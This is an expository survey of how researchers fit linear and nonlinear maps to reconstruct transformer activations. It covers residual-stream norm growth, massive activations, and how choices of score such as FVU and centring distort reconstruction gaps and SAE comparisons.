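# Linear and nonlinear reconstruction of language model activations across layers

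## What it means to reconstruct an activation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers.

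Researchers can study activations by trying to reconstruct them. They hide an activation, or compress it into a shorter description, and measure how much of it a simple function can rebuild from what is left. If a linear function rebuilds nearly everything, the activations have a simple structure, at least in the directions that the score weights most. If a nonlinear function does clearly better, the linear one has missed some of the structure. Published figures for this difference vary widely between layers and between papers, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

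### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it reads: it computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector, or embedding, and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Write h(l) for the stream as it enters layer l, a(l) for what attention adds there and m(l) for what the MLP adds. Then

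h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l), where u(l) = a(l) + m(l).

The term u(l) is the layer update. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use it in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* to measure how much each layer contributes. Computing it takes only two recorded vectors and a subtraction.

Computing u(l) is more involved than adding it. Before a block reads the stream, the model makes a normalized copy. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts from each coordinate the average of the vector's own coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

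RMSNorm(x) = g · x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n).

Here g is a list of learned factors, one per coordinate. LayerNorm has such factors too, and usually a learned constant as well. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of √12.5, about 3.54, so the output before the factors is roughly (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same output. Normalization puts every vector on a sphere of radius √n, and the factors then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. A block's computation therefore does not depend on the length of the activation. But the model normalizes only the copy, so activations in the stream keep their length, and a few very long ones can dominate a reconstruction score.

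### Two tasks

Cross-layer reconstruction predicts the activation at one layer from the activation at another. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, did this for a 48-layer GPT-2 whose activations each have 1,600 numbers. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through the model, picked a random token in each and recorded its activation at every layer. For each pair of layers, they fitted a matrix to predict the later vectors from the earlier ones and tested it on 3,000 further sentences. Their baseline was to copy the earlier vector unchanged. Since h(l+1) already contains h(l), copying can do well between neighbouring layers, so a high score for a fitted matrix means little without the copy's score for comparison.

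A map of this sort takes a single token's vector as input. The layers in between also use attention to bring in information from other tokens, and no function of a single token's vector can recover information that the vector does not already determine. The error of a linear map therefore comes from both nonlinear computation and missing context. A nonlinear map with the same single-token input helps to separate the two.

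In same-layer reconstruction, the input and the target are the same activation. Without some restriction the task is trivial, because the identity map is linear and returns the input without error. The experimenter therefore forces the activation through a code too limited to hold everything. The code may be narrow, say 64 numbers in place of 768, as in principal component analysis (PCA) and many autoencoders, or it may be sparse. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 with a dictionary of 3,072 directions. Each SAE can use at most 64 of these directions for any one token, and it rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of them plus a constant. This reconstruction is linear in the code apart from the constant, but the selection of directions is nonlinear because it changes from token to token.

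### Fitting a map and scoring it

A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, x → Wx. An affine map also adds a constant vector, x → Wx + b. The constant drops out if the average is first subtracted from both the source activations and the targets. Many papers use "linear" for both kinds of map. Yom Din and colleagues fit a matrix without a constant, while Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fits one with a constant and calls the result linear. A nonlinear map is any map that is not affine. In practice it is usually a small MLP, which multiplies by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and then multiplies by a second matrix.

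To fit a map is to choose its entries so that the squared error on a set of examples is as small as possible. For affine maps this least-squares problem has an exact solution. With centred source activations as the rows of X and centred targets as the rows of Y, the best matrix is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY,

provided the inverse exists, and the prediction is XW. An MLP has no such formula, so researchers improve it by many small steps of gradient descent and stop when it no longer gets better.

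The score has to be computed on held-out data, meaning activations not used in the fit. In the GPT-2 model whose activations have 1,600 numbers, the matrix has 1,600 free entries for each output coordinate. With 1,600 or fewer training examples, least squares can generally fit them all exactly, even if the two layers have no linear relation. An MLP can overfit in the same way, often more easily.

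Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so most authors divide it by the variance of the target. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation, which Delisle and Tan take from the training data. R² is 1 − FVU. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. A guess of x̄ for every token has an FVU of 1, and a map that does worse than this guess on held-out data scores above 1.

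Suppose four tokens have the activations (7, 1), (7, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a map reconstructs them as (7, 0), (7, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0). Every squared error is 1, so the MSE is 1. The mean activation is (4, 0), and each activation lies at squared distance 3² + 1² = 10 from it. The FVU is therefore 1/10, and R² is 0.9.

Papers that report "variance explained" do not all compute it this way. The figure in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) leaves the mean in place, and its authors point out that it is really a share of the squared length of the activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the centred score for evaluation, but for training it divides each token's error by that token's own squared length. Yom Din and colleagues compute R² separately for each coordinate and average the results. Applied to the four toy activations, these formulas disagree widely about the same reconstruction:

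| Share left unexplained | The map above | A constant guess of (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and pooled (FVU) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Pooled, mean not removed (*Deep Latents, Long Memory*) | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Each token divided by its own squared length (*SharedSAE*, training) | 0.26 | 2.60 |
| Averaged over coordinates (Yom Din and colleagues) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without centring, a constant that carries no information about the token is credited with explaining 62 percent. The coordinate average gives the small second coordinate, which the map loses entirely, the same weight as the first. Neither choice is a mistake, but two papers that both report 0.9 may be describing quite different reconstructions.

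### The reconstruction gap

The reconstruction gap is the FVU of the best linear map (with a constant term) minus the FVU of a nonlinear map on the same data under the same restriction. If the linear map leaves 0.30 of the variance unexplained and the MLP leaves 0.22, the gap is 0.08. In principle the gap cannot be negative, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can reproduce any affine one, but real experiments do produce negative differences.

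Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, compared linear maps with small MLPs on transitions between successive layers. Where errors were low, the linear maps had a relative error of 0.18 and the MLPs 0.26. Where errors were high, the MLPs did better, with 0.57 against 0.62. Yoo fitted a separate linear map around each activation, using its nearest neighbours. Together these local maps are nonlinear and can follow a curve, so their lower error on the low-error transitions does not show that those transitions are linear. The MLPs may also have needed more training or more data.

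Poor training can also inflate the gap between linear and nonlinear reconstruction. Whipp fitted an affine map to predict the output of the MLP block in GPT-2's second layer from its input. The exact solution reached an R² of 0.95, but the same map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached only about 0.25. The inputs varied some 30 million times more in their strongest direction than in their weakest, so plain gradient descent needed around 50,000 steps. A map with an extra multiplicative term reached 0.95 within about 3,000 steps. Comparing the two maps at that point would show a gap of roughly 0.7, nearly all of it due to unfinished training. To avoid this, Whipp solved the linear part exactly, froze it, and trained only the nonlinear addition until held-out error stopped falling, so that any improvement was measured against the true linear optimum.

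For a fair comparison, both maps must also use the same tokens and, in same-layer work, codes of the same size. Even one number per token can matter. When Delisle and Tan compared two kinds of SAE, one used an extra coefficient in addition to its 64. After they removed one of the 64 to match the sizes, that SAE kept 68 to 80 percent of its advantage on three models and 99.4 percent on a fourth. An exact match is harder to define between a narrow code and a sparse one, because 64 PCA numbers always refer to the same 64 directions, while 64 sparse coefficients also come with information about which directions are in use.

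A researcher can fit a map to predict either the next activation h(l+1) or only the update u(l). For an affine map the two problems have the same answer, because adding the identity matrix to the best predictor of u(l) gives the best predictor of h(l+1), with the same squared error. The FVU differs because it divides that error by the variance of the target. If the update has a hundredth of the variance of the full activation, a map with an FVU of 0.5 on the update has an FVU of only 0.005 on the full activation. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reports close to perfect linear fits between successive layers, but considerably worse fits after subtracting the earlier activation from the later one.

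Finally, both maps need the same normalization. If one map works on raw activations and the other on normalized ones, or if their errors are measured in different spaces, the difference between the errors has no clear meaning.

### Three senses of "linear"

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model computes from its internal states, care about the gap because many of their tools assume that concepts correspond to directions that can be added together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer as representing a set of features by a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature. This claim is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs all rely on it. A linear probe reads a concept off an activation with a single weighted sum, and researchers add a steering vector to the stream to push the model's behaviour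 one way. The success of these three tools is also the main evidence that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites for the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions. The review does not endorse the strong form, that all concepts do, as a universal law.

A nonlinear remainder affects these tools in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a similar gap for prediction accuracy. The gap is how often the model's output matrix yields the right token after a small MLP has corrected the activation, minus how often it does so without the correction. A large gap means the information is present at that layer, but in a form a steering vector probably cannot use. Because this gap is based on accuracy rather than variance, it need not change with the FVU gap.

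*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear hypothesis about concepts is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. The hypothesis is separate from two other claims that are also called linear.

One claim is that layers compute linearly, so that an affine map carries h(l) to h(l+1). Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", meaning that blocks read from it and write to it through matrices and that their outputs add up. They set layer normalization aside because they considered it an affine map up to a varying scale factor. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that this structure is of little use to researchers. Adding a vector v to the stream at some layer does not simply shift the final activation by v, because every later block reads a changed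 input and responds nonlinearly. The essay also notes that a network without residual connections is trivially a sum of its blocks' outputs too, with a weight of one on the last block and zero on the rest. The objection seems right about interventions. The addition in h(l) + u(l) is exact, but it does not determine how u(l) depends on h(l).

The third claim is that activations fill a flat subspace (a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart) with far fewer dimensions than the vector has numbers. This can be false even when the layers compute linearly. If activations are spread evenly around a circle and the next layer rotates them, one matrix predicts the next layer without error. But the best linear code of one number keeps only half of the variance, while the angle, also one number, reconstructs every point exactly, so the same-layer gap is 0.5. The claim can also be true when the next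 layer is nonlinear. If the activations lie on a straight line, at positions x spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the next layer holds x², the best affine prediction of x² from x is a constant, with an FVU of 1.

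## How activation size varies with depth and changes the scores

FVU is a ratio of two sums of squares, so long vectors count for far more than short ones. A token whose activation is 50 times as long as the others can count as much as 2,500 of them. In some models, lengths differ this much within a single layer. Typical lengths also tend to increase with depth, which makes raw errors from different layers hard to compare.

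### Growth along the residual stream

In the 48-layer GPT-2 that Yom Din and colleagues used, the norm (length) of a typical activation rises by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 layers, the norm grows about fivefold and the squared norm about 24-fold. Many other models also have long stretches of roughly exponential growth, at different rates. In the smallest GPT-2 models the norm grows faster than exponentially, while in some models from the research group EleutherAI it falls over some of the layers. The norm of the special token that marks the start of a text rises sharply in the first layers and then no longer follows the pattern of other tokens.

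This growth distorts comparisons of raw errors across layers. If the variance grows in proportion to the squared norm, the same reconstruction gap corresponds to a difference in mean squared error 24 times larger at layer 41 than at layer 5.

The architecture alone causes some growth. Csordás and colleagues explain that before training, every block's output has the same expected norm because every block receives a normalized input. As these outputs are added to the residual stream, its norm grows. If the outputs point in unrelated directions, the norm grows only with the square root of depth, a little less than threefold from layer 5 to layer 41. For the norm to grow by a constant percentage per layer, later blocks must add longer vectors.

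In GPT-2, the norms of the attention and MLP outputs grow at about the same rate as the norm of the residual stream, although attention falls behind from about layer 30. This growth comes at least partly from the weights. The matrices that carry information through each attention block grow by about the same percentage per layer as the block's output. When the MLPs are given random inputs of a fixed norm, their outputs also grow at this rate between layers 30 and 43. But these outputs are much larger than the ones the MLPs produce from real inputs, so the weights don't yet fully explain the growth.

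It is also unclear why training favours this growth. One hypothesis is that a block can outweigh older content more easily than it can erase it. To erase a vector v from the stream, the block has to write −v, but it reads a normalized copy of the stream, which does not contain v's original length. If the block writes a longer vector instead, the next normalization shrinks everything older. The models whose norm falls count against this hypothesis, since their blocks evidently cancel part of the stream. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also works against growth.

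### The size of each update

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each update relative to the residual stream, ‖u(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖, in Llama-3.1-70B. They averaged this ratio over ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The stream grows rapidly with depth, and the block outputs do not grow as fast.

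The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. The first layer's update is almost at right angles to the residual stream. Updates then mostly point along the stream for a short stretch, but in the rest of the first half they tend to point partly against it, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasure. After about the middle, updates tend to point along the stream again, reinforcing what is already there. The angle is a coarse measure, because an update that erases one feature and adds another can have any angle.

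Small updates can still affect the model's output. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half changed the updates of later layers much less than skipping an early layer did, but changed the next-token probabilities about as much. A score that weights directions by their variance can therefore give little weight to changes that the output depends on.

Updates of different lengths can produce the same growth rate, depending on their direction. To lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent, an update that points exactly along it must be 4.5 percent as long as the stream. An update at right angles to the stream must be √(1.045² − 1), or about 30 percent, as long, and one that points partly against it must be longer still. An update that only stretches every activation by the same factor is perfectly linear, so the growth rate indicates little about how well a linear map will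 predict the update.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan review earlier work which found that these values depend little on the input text and that attention heads direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them. Such tokens are rare, and activations of unusual length at the middle layer make up 1.4 percent of all activations there in GPT-2, 1.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

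A very small group of tokens can supply nearly all the variance. Suppose 99 of every 100 tokens lie at distance 1 from a common centre, in many different directions, while the hundredth has an extra value of 50 along one fixed direction. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or 24.75. All the other directions together have a variance of about 1, so the fixed direction holds 96 percent of the total. Subtracting the mean does not remove this imbalance, because the hundredth token shifts the mean by only 0.5 along the fixed direction and is still 49.5 away from it.

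In this example the fixed direction is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. The PC1 share is the fraction of all variance that lies along it. Delisle and Tan computed it at every depth of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, from about 65,700 activations. They number the layers from 0 and take activations at each layer's output:

| Activations | PC1 share |
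|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% |
| Layer 0 | 10% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layer 3 | 93% |
| Layer 6 | 92% |
| Layer 8 | 87% |
| Layer 9 | 78% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 | 64% |
| After final normalization | 6% |

In three untrained copies of the model, the share stays between about 4 and 5 percent at every depth, so training produces the dominance. In the trained model, most of the rise happens in layers 2 and 3. The final normalization brings all token activations to a similar length, which removes the dominance.

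The long vectors come from early MLP blocks. To test how much the model depends on them, Delisle and Tan removed the component along the middle layer's PC1 from a single MLP's output. They then measured the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the removal raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, close to the 11.8 that a uniform guess over the vocabulary would give. At layer 3 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 10.11. Removing a random direction instead barely changed the loss. The effect was smaller in Pythia-160M, where removing the component at layer 3, the layer where the PC1 share jumps, raised the loss from 3.98 to 4.75.

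Restoring the missing component at the middle layer barely helped Llama and did not help Qwen at all, so the layers between the removal and the middle layer evidently depend on it too. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, Delisle and Tan found that removing the component from either of the two early MLPs that write most strongly along PC1 left the loss almost unchanged. GPT-2 does depend on the direction, since replacing every token's PC1 coefficient at the middle layer with the average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Several blocks may write along PC1, which would explain why removing the component from one MLP had so little effect.

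A massive activation stays in the residual stream until a later block writes its opposite, so the PC1 share can remain near 93 percent for several layers. The share falls near the end, perhaps because later blocks cancel the large values or because the rest of the stream outgrows them. Between layers 4 and 10 of Pythia-160M, the ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance falls by a factor of about 17. A fourfold growth in the norm of everything outside PC1 would nearly account for this without any cancellation. The two causes can't be distinguished from the shares alone, and a PCA fitted separately at each layer may not find the same direction.

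The depth profile also differs between models. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93 to 94 percent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but 11 percent at the last layer. FVU therefore mostly measures one direction at some layers and hundreds at others when it is plotted against depth.

### A high score on the stream, none on the update

Since the best affine maps from h(l) to h(l+1) and to the update u(l) have the same squared error, their FVUs differ only in the variance that divides it. Writing Var for that variance,

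FVU of the update = FVU of the stream × Var(h(l+1)) / Var(u(l)).

If the update's centred norm (the square root of its variance) is a tenth of the stream's, its variance is a hundredth of the stream's. A stream R² of 0.99 means a stream FVU of 0.01, so the update has an FVU of 1 and an R² of 0. The best map in this case copies the activation and adds the same average update for every token. A reader who sees only the 0.99 might conclude that the layer is nearly linear, even though the map predicts nothing about how the layer's update varies between tokens.

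The table shows the stream R² that goes with two levels of success on the update:

| Centred norm of the update relative to the stream | Stream R² if update R² is 0 | Stream R² if update R² is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.03 | 0.9991 | 0.9996 |

The possible difference in stream R² between good and bad maps shrinks with the square of the updates' relative size. A drop in relative update size like the one near the middle of Llama-3.1-70B would therefore raise a linear map's stream R² even if the layers after the drop were no more linear than those before. The ratios that Csordás and colleagues report do not convert directly into these scores, because they are averages over tokens of uncentred norms, while FVU uses variances pooled over all tokens.

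That distinction matters when some activations are massive. If each of the hundred tokens in the earlier example receives an update with a variance of 0.09, a map that copies the stream and adds the average update scores an R² of 0.91 on the 99 ordinary tokens, where the stream's variance is about 1. Including the long token raises the variance to about 25.75, and the same map then scores 0.9965, entirely because the long token stays where it was.

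The opposite happens at a layer that creates massive activations. In Pythia-160M, the PC1 share rises from 59 to 93 percent in layer 3. If the variance outside PC1 stays the same, the total variance grows more than fivefold. Copying the input cannot predict this jump, and the update is no longer small relative to the residual stream. The score then depends heavily on which tokens receive the large value. If the block acts like a switch that turns on for only a few tokens, an MLP may fit it much better than an affine map can. The reconstruction gap would then be large even if the layer treated every other token linearly.

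### The dominance factor

A similar problem arises in same-layer reconstruction, where there is no update to fall back on. The squared error of a reconstruction splits by Pythagoras into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and so does the variance. If w is the PC1 share, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1).

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance, and the FVU computed there is the content error. Their SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly: less than 0.3 percent of the reconstruction error lies along it. The first term then nearly vanishes, leaving

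content error ≈ total FVU / (1 − w).

The multiplier 1 / (1 − w) is the dominance factor. In Delisle and Tan's measurements on nine models it predicts the ratio of content error to total FVU to within 0.2 percent. Six of the nine show how much it varies:

| Model (middle layer) | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.020 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
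| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 890 |

The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the content variance unexplained. They have the lowest total FVU of the six but also the highest content error. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU, about 180 times Qwen's, yet its SAEs reconstruct the content better than Qwen's do. Comparing models by total FVU would therefore mostly rank them by PC1 share.

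Reconstruction gaps shrink in the same way. Subtracting the equation for a nonlinear map from the equation for a linear one gives

total gap = w × (gap along PC1) + (1 − w) × (content gap).

Suppose the PC1 share is 0.97 and both maps rebuild PC1 perfectly. A content gap of 0.10 then becomes a total gap of 0.003, which rounds to 0.00. A small error along PC1 can even reverse the sign of the total gap. If the MLP misses 0.5 percent of the variance along PC1 and the linear map misses none, the total gap becomes 0.003 − 0.97 × 0.005, or about −0.002. The linear map then scores slightly higher, although the MLP explains 10 percentage points more of the content.

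The equation can also give a total gap when a linear and a nonlinear map reconstruct the content equally well. If the linear map misses 20 percent of the variance along PC1, the nonlinear map misses none, and the two do equally well elsewhere, a PC1 share of 0.93 gives a total gap of nearly 0.19. Delisle and Tan's near-perfect PC1 reconstruction applies to SAEs, which take as input the activation they reconstruct. A map between layers is not guaranteed to reconstruct PC1 as well, especially across a layer that creates massive activations, so its error along PC1 needs to be measured separately from the rest.

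Text length can also change the score. Suppose the only massive activation in each text is at the first token and is again 50 times as large as the ordinary spread. The PC1 share is then about 95 percent for texts of 128 tokens and about 71 percent for texts of 1,024 tokens. A content error of 0.25 would give a total FVU of about 0.012 on the short texts and 0.073 on the long ones. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens, so the shares in the table may not carry over to longer texts.

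### Dividing by length is a nonlinear step

Rescaling every activation to the same length removes the differences in size, but it is itself a nonlinear operation. Dividing by the norm maps v and 10v to the same vector, whereas a linear function would map 10v to ten times its output for v.

Take a unit vector v and the four inputs v, −v, 10v and −10v, and let the target for each input be the unit vector in the same direction: v, −v, v and −v. The best linear map multiplies every input by some number c. For each sign, the squared errors add up to

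(1 − c)² + (1 − 10c)²,

which is smallest at c = 11/101, or about 0.11. The short inputs come out at only 0.11 of the correct length and the long ones at 1.09. The remaining error is 0.80, out of a total target variance of 2, so the FVU is 0.40. Adding a constant does not help, because the inputs and the targets both average to zero. If the researcher divides each input by its norm before fitting, the error is exactly zero.

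A reconstruction gap of 0.40 on these points would therefore reflect only a difference in length. The size of the effect depends on how much the lengths differ and on the directions of the vectors. If the longer inputs are only twice as long as the shorter ones, the best linear map leaves 10 percent unexplained. In the example, the long and short vectors lie on the same line. If the long ones had a separate direction, as massive activations roughly do, a linear map could shrink that direction without changing the others.

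Normalizing the inputs can also remove information that the target contains. If each of the same four inputs is its own target, the identity map, which is linear, makes no error. Dividing by the norm removes the lengths, so v and 10v become the same input, and the best prediction for both is 5.5v. The FVU is again 0.40, and no nonlinear map of the normalized inputs can do better.

The right treatment depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether a block's own computation is linear should use normalized inputs, because those are the block's actual inputs. A test of whether an affine map carries the stream from h(l) to h(l+1) should count the normalization as part of the layer. In the example with unit-length targets, the varying scale factor that Elhage and colleagues set aside is enough to leave 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

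### What each remedy discards

The common remedies act on different parts of the problem. Applied to the example of 99 ordinary tokens and one long one, they give:

| Remedy | Variance left along the massive direction | Affine? | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor per layer | 96% | yes | the layer's overall size |
| Unit length for each token | about 1% | no | the length of every activation |
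| Dropping the long token | near 0 | yes, for the tokens kept | everything about that token |
| Removing PC1 | 0 | yes | one coordinate of every token |

Scaling each layer's activations by a single factor, as Razzhigaev and colleagues do in their linearity score, makes squared errors comparable between layers whose activations differ in size. This scaling doesn't change FVU, because it multiplies the error and the variance by the same number. It corrects for norm growth but not for massive activations.

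Setting each token to unit length deals with both problems. Delisle and Tan tested this on SAEs that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 activations after centring and normalizing each token. The content error was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations and 1.03 times on the normalized ones. However, normalization is nonlinear, and it nearly erases the ordinary content of long tokens. For example, if an activation has a value of 50 along the massive direction and 1 elsewhere, rescaling shrinks the 1 to about 0.02. Normalization gives every token about the same total weight, but in a long token nearly all of that weight goes to the massive value.

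Dropping tokens keeps the remaining problem linear, and the first position of a text is a natural one to drop because many massive activations occur there. Without it, the PC1 share falls from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but stays at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan also found a matching difference when they replaced each token's PC1 coefficient at the middle layer with the average for that position in the text. Llama's loss did not change, so its coefficient depends on little besides position. Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, which suggests that its large values appear at positions that differ from text to text.

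A cutoff on the norm can exclude tokens with unusually large activations at any position. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen Scope, a released collection of SAEs for Qwen models that were trained with extreme activations left out. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of the activations, and the ratio of content error to total FVU fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Because all three cutoffs removed about the same number of activations, few can have norms between 5 and 20 times the median, so the exact threshold hardly matters at those layers. It may matter more in models whose norms are spread more smoothly. Excluding these activations also means that the score no longer covers the tokens on which attention relies most.

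*Deep Latents, Long Memory* uses a gentler form of exclusion when measuring the similarity between activations at different distances in a text. It keeps every token, but for each layer and text it sets any coordinate below the 5th percentile or above the 95th to that percentile. This clipping limits the weight of a few very large coordinates. The paper also does not interpret its results at the largest distances, because they involve the first token, whose activation is atypical. For a reconstruction score, however, clipping would be drastic, because it is nonlinear and alters a tenth of all values whether or not they are outliers. Even if the coordinates followed a normal distribution with no outliers, clipping would remove about 17 percent of their variance.

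Removing PC1 is a linear operation that keeps every token. Delisle and Tan use it both to score reconstructions and, in a modified form of SAE training, to improve them. It also discards any ordinary information that lies along PC1, but for many purposes this seems to be little. On four text-classification tasks, the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the activations with and without PC1 differed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all eight models tested. In GPT-2, the main loss they found was of information about a token's position. A linear regression on the full activation predicted the logarithm of the position with an R² of 0.99, which fell to 0.83 without PC1. The R² for the logarithm of the token's frequency was 0.94 either way.

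These results apply to middle layers, where massive activations account for most of PC1. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11 percent of the variance, the same procedure may discard a direction of ordinary content. The share of variance that content error covers also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, it falls from 95 percent at the embedding to 7 percent at layer 3. The two scores are still useful if the author reports the PC1 share with them.

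Whitening goes further and rescales all principal components towards equal variance. This is a linear change of coordinates, but it gives low-variance directions much more weight in the score. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on whitened activations had 39 percent less content error than standard SAEs, compared with 38 percent less when they removed PC1. The whitened SAEs' total FVU was 2.4 times the standard value, however, so which kind of SAE scores better depends on which error the researcher reports.

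Another approach is to change the model instead of the score. DINOv2, a transformer that processes images, also has massive activations, and its PC1 share is 96 percent. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for it have a total FVU of 0.013 and a content error of 0.343. Some versions of the model have registers, which are extra tokens that hold no part of the image and can carry the large values instead. These versions have a PC1 share of about 4 percent over the image tokens, and their total FVU and content error are nearly equal.

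## Linear maps fitted between layers

Researchers first fitted maps between layers to read a model's predictions before its last layer. The simplest way to read them is the logit lens, which guesses the next token by multiplying a middle-layer activation by the output matrix that the model normally applies after the last layer. This method assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end. Yom Din and colleagues asked whether a fitted matrix could map middle-layer activations to last-layer activations more accurately than copying them unchanged.

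### One matrix for each pair of layers

They fitted matrices for the 48-layer GPT-2 and for a 24-layer BERT, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In both models, the matrices had higher R² scores than copying. The scores appear only as heat maps with one cell per pair of layers, which show the broad pattern but not the exact values at a given distance between layers. In BERT, copying failed between most pairs. One likely reason is that BERT normalizes the residual stream itself after each block, so an activation no longer contains the previous one unchanged. The fitted matrices did much better, and their region of high scores has two humps that roughly match the first and second halves of the model.

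Some of a fitted matrix's advantage over copying comes from rescaling. In GPT-2 the norm of a typical activation grows about fivefold between layers 5 and 41. If every coordinate had a mean of zero and only grew fivefold, copying would leave (5 − 1)²/5², or 64 percent, of the variance unexplained, while a matrix would leave none. Copying therefore gets worse as the distance between layers grows, even where the model only rescales its activations.

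Yom Din and colleagues also tested whether the matrices improved predictions. They mapped each layer's activation to the last layer and compared the resulting top token with the model's final ranking. From GPT-2's early layers, this token was the model's first choice 28 to 45 percent of the time and among its top ten choices 62 to 82 percent of the time. Up to layer 44, the fitted matrix beat copying the activation unchanged by more than 20 percent on first choices. In BERT's first ten layers, copying almost never gave a token near the top of the model's ranking, while the matrices did so in 8 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the layer and how many top choices counted.

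The BERT result also shows how a lack of context limits these maps. Yom Din and colleagues recorded only masked positions, where every vector starts out encoding just the mask symbol and its position. No function of that starting vector, however flexible, can recover the missing word. From layer 3 on, after attention has brought in some of the sentence, the fitted matrix gave BERT's top prediction more than a quarter of the time.

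The maps also worked well on other kinds of text. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted matrices on Wikipedia and tested them on news sentences, or the reverse, first-choice agreement for a 24-layer GPT-2 fell by 5.5 and 8 percent on average. For BERT it changed by about 1 percent or less. Agreement was nearly the same at the same relative depth across four sizes of GPT-2.

R² was a less reliable guide to predictions in later layers. In one experiment, Yom Din and colleagues mixed real layers with fitted matrices and chose the mixture with the highest product of R² scores. This choice worked well when the mixture used up to half of the real layers, but with more real layers, other mixtures predicted better.

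Copying an activation and multiplying it by a matrix are both linear, so the difference between their results does not measure the gap between linear and nonlinear reconstruction. Yom Din and colleagues list affine and nonlinear maps as options they did not try.

Other researchers have studied the fitted matrix itself. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large matrix entries, to map each layer's activations back to the input embeddings and forward to the last layer. It then measures the angle through which each map turns the activations, as a rough distance from the current token and from the next one. This angle does not measure how well the map fits.

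### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed a similar method, the tuned lens, at about the same time. Yom Din and colleagues describe two differences from their own work. The tuned lens is affine, so it adds a constant vector, and its training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an error in the predicted probabilities, instead of the squared error in the activation. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

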